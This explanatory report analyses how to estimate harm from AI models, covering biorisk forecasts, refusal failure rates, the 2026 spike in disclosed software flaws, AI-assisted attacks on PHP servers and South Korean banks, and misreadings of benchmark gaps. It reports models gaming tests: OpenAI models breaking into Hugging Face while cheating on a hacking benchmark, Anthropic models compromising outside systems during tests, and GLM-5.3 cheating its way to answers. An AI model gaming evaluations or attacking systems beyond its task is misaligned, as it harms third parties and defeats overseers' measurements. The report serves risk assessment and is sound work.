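In biology, researchers have more often asked for the probability of the final harm. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The 1.2-percentage-point increase implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

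Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that the experts' estimate of the risk did not rise to 1.5% after o3 reached the threshold. Parry and colleagues questioned 77 people well after that, for the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different people and the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that forecasters may treat a test result as more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened.

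Williams and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median forecast was 1.25%, slightly lower than the forecast for the test score. That is odd, because enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus should be much stronger evidence of danger than answering test questions correctly.

In the trial, access to models that scored very well on the virology test did not make novices more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

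Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying trial result would change the forecast. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk. The forecasters presumably expected other obstacles to remain, such as the small number of people who want to cause an epidemic.

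Forecasters disagreed about the baseline risk far more than they expected any result to change it. The median estimate of annual risk in the first survey was 0.3%, but this wasn't a consensus. A quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

Safeguards affected the forecasts almost as much as AI ability did. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make an influenza virus, the experts' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

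Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a similar forecast by multiplying six quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, and how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic. The model covers epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Righetti then supposed that AI helped with planning an attack and enabled an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk rose only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because Righetti assumed that most of the newly capable people would be less likely to try than trained biologists.

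Eleven reviewers gave similar figures, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis. Righetti also co-wrote the survey by Williams and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. The uncertainty is also very large. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

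The novice trial did not show that mid-2025 models met Righetti's condition. The upper bound of the 95% interval for the difference on the trial's core tasks was 6.9 percentage points, below the required ten. But most participants were undergraduates, they had only eight weeks, and the tasks were less demanding than making an influenza virus.

### Multiplying failure rates by prevalence and severity

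For everyday harms from chatbots, a simpler calculation can at least indicate the order of magnitude. It multiplies a model's failure rate by how common the harmful requests are, as Yu and colleagues did for Claude 3 Haiku on self-harm and hate. They also covered two more common categories:

| Category | Requests not refused | Share of all requests | Unrefused per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
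| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last two results follow from Yu and colleagues' formula but differ from their printed figures of about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. The printed figures put the two categories in the wrong order, perhaps because someone swapped them.

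The method shows why the same gap between two models can matter much more in one category than in another. If one model fails to refuse 3% of requests and another 2%, the difference is about 0.5 requests per 100,000 for self-harm and 59 for sexual content.

Severity can reverse that comparison. If an unrefused request about self-harm did a thousand times as much harm as one for sexual content, self-harm would be the larger problem despite being so rare. That ratio is invented, and a defensible one is hard to find. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for their levels. Many used scales such as 1 to 5, which are unsuitable for multiplication because a harm rated 4 may be far more than twice as bad as one rated 2.

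The prevalence figures come from conversations with ordinary users, so they are better suited to common harms than to deliberate attacks. A sample of chatbot conversations may include nobody planning a serious attack, and multiplying by the rate in that sample could give an estimate of zero for the most serious risks. A determined attacker will also keep rewording a request until it works.

Murray and colleagues describe another way to handle such uncertainty, a 2025 scheme that sorts likelihood and severity into bands spanning orders of magnitude. The bands avoid false precision but are too coarse for most comparisons between models. If the pilot's experts were right that a better model would add 10% to 50% to expected harm, both models would usually fall into the same band.

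### Should experts estimate the harm directly?

Critics of the stepwise method argue that researchers should describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and ask them how much damage it will do. The experts could draw on everything known about the model, including how it behaves in long attacks, instead of a score on one or two benchmarks. They could also account for effects that SaferAI's risk models leave out, such as profitable attacks attracting more criminals, heavy losses leading companies to improve their defences, and the easiest targets eventually running out.

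The critics also think that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. Experts may agree on the chance of success at each stage but disagree about the total damage. They must then disagree about how the stages combine, and the researchers' choice of formula hides that disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reply that a narrow question makes experts more likely to picture the same attack. When experts estimate total damage directly, one may imagine a year of small thefts and another a single catastrophe, so their answers would differ even if they agreed about what AI can do. Experts in the researchers' workshops also found narrow questions easier to answer, and some older studies of elicitation found that breaking a question into parts gave better estimates.

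The stepwise method also shows where the added risk comes from. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.1, which makes harm about four times as high. Because the factors multiply, the model calculates each one's share of the increase from its logarithm. Success accounts for 50% of the increase, the number of attackers for 29%, attempts for 13% and damage for 7%. Defenders can use these shares, which a single estimate of total damage would not include, to decide what to work on first.

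SaferAI's researchers accept that their models treat the factors as independent and leave out how attackers and defenders react. Adding these links would require experts to estimate even more numbers. The researchers would like to collect both direct and stepwise estimates and use the direct ones to check the stepwise ones, but have lacked the time and money.

The critics have the stronger case on total harm, because leaving out a reaction can change the result more than better estimates of each stage would improve it. The stepwise method is more useful for estimating the gap between two models, since some of its errors affect both models equally and cancel out of the ratio. But people can interpret even a narrow question differently. SaferAI's pilot asked about a single step, yet two people misread the question and the others disagreed about what the benchmark meant.

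There is little evidence about which method predicts better, because data on harm caused by AI are scarce and nobody has tested these models thoroughly against real attacks. Forecasts of experiments provide a partial test, and their results favour neither method. The virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey directly forecast a result in a subject they knew well, but were further from the actual result than the superforecasters. Researchers could ask one group of experts to forecast the next trial directly and another to estimate each stage, then see which group comes closer.

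## Records of attacks and vulnerabilities outside the laboratory

Nobody keeps a complete count of attacks and what they cost, so analysts have to check forecasts of AI-enabled damage against partial records. Software makers publish the flaws they fix, security companies count attempts to exploit them, and victims report some of their losses. For 2026, these records are good evidence that AI changed how many flaws people find, but much weaker evidence about how much harm better models have added.

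### Disclosed flaws

Most publicly reported software flaws are listed in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. Epoch AI counted the high and critical entries from 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, and the July figure was roughly five times the earlier record.

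These multiples can change as people correct old entries. The first version of Epoch AI's analysis, *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), put June at more than 3.5 times the previous record. Revisions then raised that record from about 440 to 490, and June's multiple fell to just over three.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives totals for everyone who reports to the catalogue, and these kept rising into the autumn:

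| Month | High or critical | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 monthly average | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

October's count of serious flaws was 5.2 times the 2025 average. The count fell in April, the month of the announcement, but this is poor evidence against an effect of Mythos Preview, because the catalogue records when someone published a flaw, not when they found it, and Anthropic's partners had been using the model before April. OpenAI started a similar programme for defenders on 7 May, so the monthly totals can't separate flaws found with Mythos Preview from those found with GPT-5.5.

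A change in reporting habits can also produce a spike in recorded vulnerabilities. The Linux project began assigning its own vulnerability entries in February 2024 and soon added thousands for old bug fixes. Epoch AI pointed out that companies also searched harder for flaws in 2026 and spent more on doing so. It cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

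AI still probably explains much of the rise. The security company VulnCheck found a 563% increase in disclosures for Google's Chrome browser, and Google was one of Anthropic's partners. Mozilla, another partner, said its Firefox team had been working "around the clock" with leading models since February. It is unknown how much of the rise came from better models and how much from extra searching.

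More disclosures don't necessarily mean more harm. A severity score describes how bad an attack through a flaw could be, not whether anyone carries one out. Attackers could exploit 20 of 1,600 serious flaws in an ordinary month and still only 20 of 8,000 in a month like October. Harm could even fall if defenders fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

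Security researchers found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, in audits with OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Both flaws had a severity score of 9.2 and could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October.

Attackers had started before then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. A day after the fixes, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Even so, banks in Japan went offline, a harm that a count of successful attacks would leave out.

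Counts of attempts are hard to interpret because one computer can send thousands of requests and separate campaigns can look alike. Fastly, another internet company, saw two such campaigns running at the same time. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) counted sources instead and found 1,187 internet addresses in five days. New sources held steady at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday, with no sign of mass exploitation. CrowdSec attributed this to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably on a standard PHP installation.

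A more serious case came to light on 29 October. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, described a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, out of 240 that the attackers had picked from about 19,000. The attackers concentrated on two firewalls that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. This small campaign probably mattered more than millions of failed attempts, and it began after officials had said that they saw no successes.

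Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but this doesn't establish that a model wrote the exploit or chose the targets. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group partly because of the language and AI models the attackers used, though other groups could use the same ones. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on Dream's report.

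In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the events of October had been an emergency or an overreaction. The lack of reported mass attacks fits either answer. The flaws may have been too awkward to exploit widely, or fast patching may have protected the servers that attackers would have hit. Comparing servers patched early with similar ones patched late would help to separate these explanations, provided the late ones were monitored well enough to detect a break-in.

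### The breaches of South Korean financial firms

Attacks on South Korean financial firms had real victims, and investigators recovered some of the attacker's files. The first breaches came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people had been affected by 6 October. Eight days later, the financial regulator's count had reached 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The regulator still described the use of AI agents as suspected.

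The harm varied widely between the banks. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. A count of breached banks would give all three breaches the same weight.

The evidence about AI comes mainly from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is a Chinese tool that uses a language model to automate penetration testing. According to Lee's summary of CrowdStrike's findings in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker mainly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that CrowdStrike found session histories and configuration files in directories the attacker had left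 open. The targets in those files overlapped with the banks already named in the news.

A US House report by the Homeland Security Committee and a second committee also links the breaches to an AI testing tool and a DeepSeek model. It cites "public reports" for this, so it doesn't add independent evidence. South Korean officials had named ARTEX the day before CrowdStrike published, which gives some separate support for the tool's use. The details about which models ran it come from CrowdStrike's files.

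There is therefore good evidence that someone used ARTEX, with a DeepSeek model, against several of these banks. It is much less certain that the same person attacked all 16 firms. Police were still considering both an individual and an organised group, and most of the 28 internet addresses they had identified were used to hide the attacker's traces. A CV that the attacker drafted with Claude Code is a weak clue to their identity because its personal details are inconsistent, implying an age of 19 in one place and 26 in another.

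The attacker's skill is also inferred. Nobody has shown that this attacker lacked skills, although President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now makes it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". He may be right, and RAND's retest with Claude Code also suggests this. The public accounts also don't establish how many of the decisive steps the model took without guidance.

The biggest unknown is what the attacker could have done without AI. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, and the head of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Ordinary tools might have been enough against some of these firms. AI may have helped mainly by letting one attacker try many firms quickly, which would raise the number of attempts more than the chance of each one succeeding.

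Investigators could test this by building copies of the breached systems and running ARTEX against them with several models, then giving human testers conventional tools and the same amount of time. If ARTEX succeeded equally often with an older model, the newer model added little to these attacks. If human testers also got in but took a week per bank, AI mostly made the attacks faster.

The case is a reason not to look only at the highest-scoring models on a benchmark. An earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, had scored less than half as high as GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking challenges. V4.1-Flash may be better or worse than V4 Pro, but an attacker whose targets have basic security lapses may not need the highest-scoring model, and a cheap one inside a well-built tool could be enough.

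Others have apparently used the same tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second campaign against several high-value targets. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in December US officials said they believed hackers had used ARTEX in intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA. The officials also said ARTEX had likely been used against an FBI database. Their confidence about who attacked does not establish what the AI contributed.

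### What AI developers and insurers can see

An AI developer can often see more of a model's role in an attack than the victim can, because it has the requests people sent. Its misuse reports can show what attackers asked for and whether the model complied. But the developer may not learn whether the attack worked, and it sees nothing when someone runs an open-weight model privately. The South Korean attacker used models from at least three companies and, in CrowdStrike's view, probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so each company would have seen only part of the operation. A rise in the number of banned accounts could also reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

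AI developers have documented some accidental attacks by their own models more fully than most criminal attacks are documented. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. Anthropic then reported that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, though without using complex flaws. These incidents are strong evidence that models can attack real systems, but because no criminals were involved, they don't show how often criminals will use models this way.

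Insurance claims give a dollar amount for an attack, which misuse reports usually can't. However, claims data leave out uninsured victims, and policies cap what the insurer pays. With a $5 million cap, if a loss grew from $4 million to $40 million, the payout would rise only from $4 million to $5 million. Claims can also take years to settle, so the latest year's total is usually incomplete.

Other financial figures need similar care. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at South Korea's five largest lenders fell 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Some customers may have left because of the breaches, but deposits also move for other reasons, and money transferred to another bank is not a loss to society.

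### Why recorded attacks and actual attacks can diverge

Better detection can make a falling number of attacks look like a rising one. Suppose attacks drop from 100 to 80 a year, while AI helps defenders raise the share they detect from 30% to 60%. Recorded attacks then rise from 30 to 48. If attackers use AI to hide better, a rising number can look like a falling one. Both sides can use the same models, so it isn't obvious whether the recorded trend is too high or too low.

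Investigators are also more likely to identify AI in careless attacks. CrowdStrike could name the models used in South Korea because the attacker had left files exposed, and a more careful attacker might have left no sign of AI. But officials may be quick to suspect AI when an attack is unusually fast or when AI involvement would make their own failures look more excusable.

Delays in discovering and reporting attacks make recent counts too low. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, describes a campaign that had run for years before US authorities announced in August that they had disrupted it. If victims discover only half of all attacks within six months, the count for the latest half-year will be about half its eventual size, and a true doubling of attacks would look like no change. Analysts can reduce this error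 by allowing the same time for discovery in every period, for example by counting only attacks that victims discovered within six months.

Even a complete count of attacks would not show how many would have happened without AI. InsiderPH's *CrowdStrike flags AI-driven cyberattacks on global financial firms* (2026) reports that hands-on intrusions at financial institutions, in which a person directs the attack, rose by 43% over two years, or about 20% a year. The figures appeared only a month after the Mythos Preview announcement. Another 20% rise the next year would only continue the trend. If AI agents replaced human operators, the count of hands-on intrusions could even fall while total attacks increased.

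A comparison group is the best available substitute for the missing history. If AI especially helps with one kind of attack, that kind should increase more than others after a new model becomes available. The comparison is imperfect because criminals can switch between kinds of attack and several models usually come out within a few months of each other.

### Checking a forecast of tenfold damage

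Three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Chmura (2026) wrote in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that exploitation of known but unpatched flaws would likely increase over the following months. This forecast is almost impossible to check because it is so vague that both a 5% rise and a tenfold rise would fit it.

A forecaster who predicts a tenfold increase in damage must state the baseline. Suppose ransomware cost small companies a recorded $100 million last year and would cost 20% more this year without new AI. Tenfold damage would mean $1 billion if the baseline is last year's total, or $1.2 billion if it is the total expected this year without new AI. A recorded total of $300 million this year would be 2.5 times the level expected without new AI.

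That result would be strong evidence against the forecast, though victims might have reported a smaller share of the damage. For the true multiplier to be ten, that share would have to have fallen by three quarters, for example from 40% to 10%. An assessor could check this by surveying a random sample of companies in both years, including those that had reported nothing.

Forecasts often depend on conditions too. SaferAI's risk models, for instance, assume that defenders do nothing new. If defences improve and damage only doubles, the experts may still have been right about what AI adds for attackers. Forecasters should also predict each of the four factors of expected harm. If attempts rise tenfold while the success rate falls by 80%, and nothing else changes, damage doubles. A forecaster who had predicted each factor could then see that the error was in the success rate.

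A few very large losses can dominate a yearly total. CrowdStrike's figures include a reported $2.02 billion in digital assets that North Korean hackers stole in 2025. Adding such thefts to a total for small-business ransomware would hide any change in the ransomware losses being forecast. Forecasters can avoid this by defining the category in advance and giving a range for the typical loss as well as the total.

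### What a quiet year can show about rare events

A tenfold increase in a common attack is easy to detect. If 20 incidents a year become 200, chance is not a plausible explanation. For rare disasters, the same increase may be invisible. If disasters occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

P(none) = e^(−λt)

If disasters happen once every ten years on average, the chance of a year without one is 90%. If AI raised the rate tenfold, to an average of one a year, that chance would still be 37%.

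Sceptics observed that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe, but a short quiet period can rule out only frequent catastrophes, which hardly anyone had predicted. Even eight months without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate up to about 4.5 a year.

For epidemics, waiting is even less informative. Suppose someone considers the two estimates of annual risk from Williams and colleagues' survey, 0.3% and 1.5%, equally likely. Ten years without a large human-caused epidemic should raise their probability for the lower figure only from 50% to 53%. Distinguishing the two estimates through outcomes alone could take centuries, during which AI would change.

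Researchers can learn faster from near misses, such as intrusions into power or hospital networks that someone stops before any damage occurs. If there are 50 near misses a year and AI doubles them, the change should be visible within a year or so. To work out how much the risk of disaster has changed, researchers would also have to estimate what fraction of near misses would have become disasters. That fraction can change too, because an AI agent may cause damage before a defender can respond.

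## How governments and legislators read score gaps

Governments and legislators can't wait years for attack records to show how dangerous a model is, so they rely heavily on test scores and estimates of how far one model lags behind another. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The chairmen wrote in the foreword that the assumption that these models are "safely six months behind the American frontier no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

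The chairmen's main example is GLM-5.3. They cite an American developer's finding that it could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model that five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. Their description fits the study by Fasano and colleagues. The chairmen add that NIST had identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that people could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

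This is good evidence that one dangerous skill reached open-weight models in under six months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for another two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

The evidence is weaker for hacking as a whole. On Barry's cyber index, the same model was six to seven months behind. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. NIST's ranking can't settle the question because it compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight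 models.

The chairmen's argument depends more on the word "safely" than on the six months. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release in April, a model with the same ability and removable safeguards was a concern in August and would still have been one in October. The danger comes from what the model can do and who can use it, and the chairmen were right to stress that users can remove safeguards when a model's weights are public.

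They also present the South Korean bank breaches as an early warning. But the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model that wasn't at the frontier, so the breaches don't show that the lag has shrunk.

Most of the investigation concerned ordinary businesses. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day. GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits is little evidence of how dangerous that assistant is, and if Airbnb stopped using Qwen, attackers would still have GLM-5.3. The committees have other concerns, including dependence on Chinese suppliers. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they warn removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers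 billions. Those concerns may be justified, but hacking scores are not evidence for or against them.

The Select Committee has also received very different estimates of the lag. Its April 2025 report on DeepSeek put the American lead at about three months instead of the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A year later, Mahmood (2026) told the same committee in testimony that Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. The two figures probably measure different things, rather than showing that the lead more than doubled in a year, because an average over several years can't show how far behind one company's model is today.

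### Coding scores and military risk

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argued that officials should pay less attention to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Writing in June 2026 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler pointed out that a Chinese model able to run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American model were better. Remler also argued that focusing on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and "defeatism when the gap narrows".

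This objection to the six-month framing is sound, but what a model can do still differs from what it adds to attackers' existing abilities. Remler cites a group, probably Chinese, that used Anthropic's model to automate almost all of a campaign. A Chinese model of equal ability would add little to that group's skill, but no American company could monitor the group's use or cut it off. To estimate how much that matters, an assessor would need to know how often monitoring stops attackers now.

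Remler also uses programming scores as evidence of military usefulness. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, leading Chinese models solved about 50%, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved more than 55%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8% and GLM-5 scored 56.2%, compared with 54% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Opus 4.6. Remler judges the Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but too immature for wider military use.

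The case for "immature" is better supported. Remler notes that weapons have little power to spare for running a model, that a networked model may respond too slowly, and that jamming and damaged sensors degrade its performance. Armed forces would also have to connect models to old software and learn when to trust the models.

The claim that models are useful in intelligence work needs more evidence, because neither benchmark tests such work. A model that can repair software may still misjudge which of two conflicting reports to believe. Remler adds that procurement records show China's military adopting these models, and that American forces reportedly used Claude in planning strikes on more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Both suggest that armed forces find models useful, but neither shows how much a model improved the work or how much five more points would help. Researchers could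 test this by having analysts work through the same reports with a stronger model, a weaker model or only their existing software, then comparing speed and mistakes.

### A virology score above the human average

*Red Lines* includes among its biological evidence DeepSeek-R1's score of 38.6% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Remler concludes that the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures and reason about pathogens better than trained virologists. This conclusion is reasonable if it refers to answering written questions, but in Active Site's trial, models with high scores on this test gave novices no clear advantage on the core laboratory tasks.

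Remler acknowledges that it "remains unclear" how such abilities translate into misuse. Harvard's Belfer Center lists obstacles that a question-and-answer test leaves out, including the need for equipment, trained staff, suppliers of synthetic DNA and a way to check that a design works. It says these obstacles are weakening but still important. A claim that R1 adds biological risk would need a test comparing people using R1 with people using the other tools available at the time. R1 came out in January 2025, so by the time of Remler's report it was part of the baseline for any newer model.

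The refusal rates in Remler's figures changed much more than the virology scores. Between releases, the refusal rate on one set of harmful biological questions fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. If people can reach a model only through its developer's service, a fall like that could increase risk more than a gain of several points on a knowledge test. It matters less for an open-weight model, because a determined user could have removed the refusals anyway.

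Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Lauryn Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A small score gap matters to this argument because customers give up little quality when they choose the cheaper model. Testing the argument requires data on prices and adoption, but no estimate of harm. The same gap would be poor evidence that the cheaper model is almost as dangerous.

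### Common misreadings

The simplest mistake is to treat points as units of risk. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese version of *Red Lines*, introduces this mistake. Its opening summary says that the gap on coding tests has "narrowed" to 5–10 percentage points and that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Remler's scores for the two coding tests come from a single period, so they can't show narrowing, and not all the gaps fall in that range. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5 was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, while Kimi K2.5 was 14 points behind Opus 4.6. On biology, the translation goes further than Remler, who wrote that Chinese models were "increasingly useful for relevant tasks". It suggests that their ability with biological weapons may match that of American models, which a virology quiz can't establish.

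Saturated tests can make unequal models look equal. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview include several near-ties:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.0% | −2.8 points |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 |
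| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model six months older, though an official who saw only the first four rows might think that China had caught up. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had reported that GLM-5.2 impressed people with its ability to match the agentic skills of models like Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, whose tasks are not public, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and well below even Opus 4.6.

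A very small lead on one hacking test can mislead in the same way. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, "narrowly edging out" Mythos 5 at 83.8%. CyberGym has about 1,500 tasks, so the 0.7-point lead is only half its standard error. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored lower than Western ones on other security and coding tests. A specialist quoted by SC Media UK, discussing the earlier GLM-5.2, said that a model good at detecting flaws may still struggle to confirm them, write a reliable exploit or complete the stages of a real attack.

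An average can also hide whether a model has passed an important threshold. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's account, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. But a model could score about 55% by fully exploiting 55% of the flaws and making no progress on the rest, or by earning nine of the sixteen achievements on every flaw and never completing an exploit. Only the first model would give an attacker a working exploit. Fasano and colleagues' finding about complete exploits is therefore better evidence for the House committees' claim than the similar averages are. In its assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI addressed this problem by charting on how many flaws each model reached each milestone.

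Leaving out the baseline can make a risk look too small as well as too large. GLM-5.3 appears to add nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but many attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview. The best open-weight model that CAISI had tested by July, Kimi K3, scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 was therefore an advance of about 22 points for someone limited to open models, if Z.ai's test was comparable to CAISI's. The advance was much smaller for a group that could already get past a closed model's safeguards.

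Test conditions often differ too. Remler charted the best American and Chinese scores on Cybench under the heading "A Widening Cyber Gap". Some scores came from a standard test that allowed 30 interactions, while Anthropic and xAI tested their own models with their own agent software, sometimes on only 35 of the 40 tasks. Remler disclosed this and noted that better software raises scores on identical tasks. Part of the widening may therefore come from differences in testing. Remler's second chart is more useful because it marks the method behind each score.

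CAISI found that a prompt alone can have a similar effect. It ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. That difference is larger than any of the mathematics gaps in the table. CAISI also switched the American models' safeguards back on to measure how readily the public versions would assist with misuse, so comparing those results with the ability scores would be meaningless. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), so evaluators should also check how a model reached its answers.

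### From scores to decisions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The main trigger is the amount of computing used in training, because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk, and benchmark results are among the criteria it can consider.

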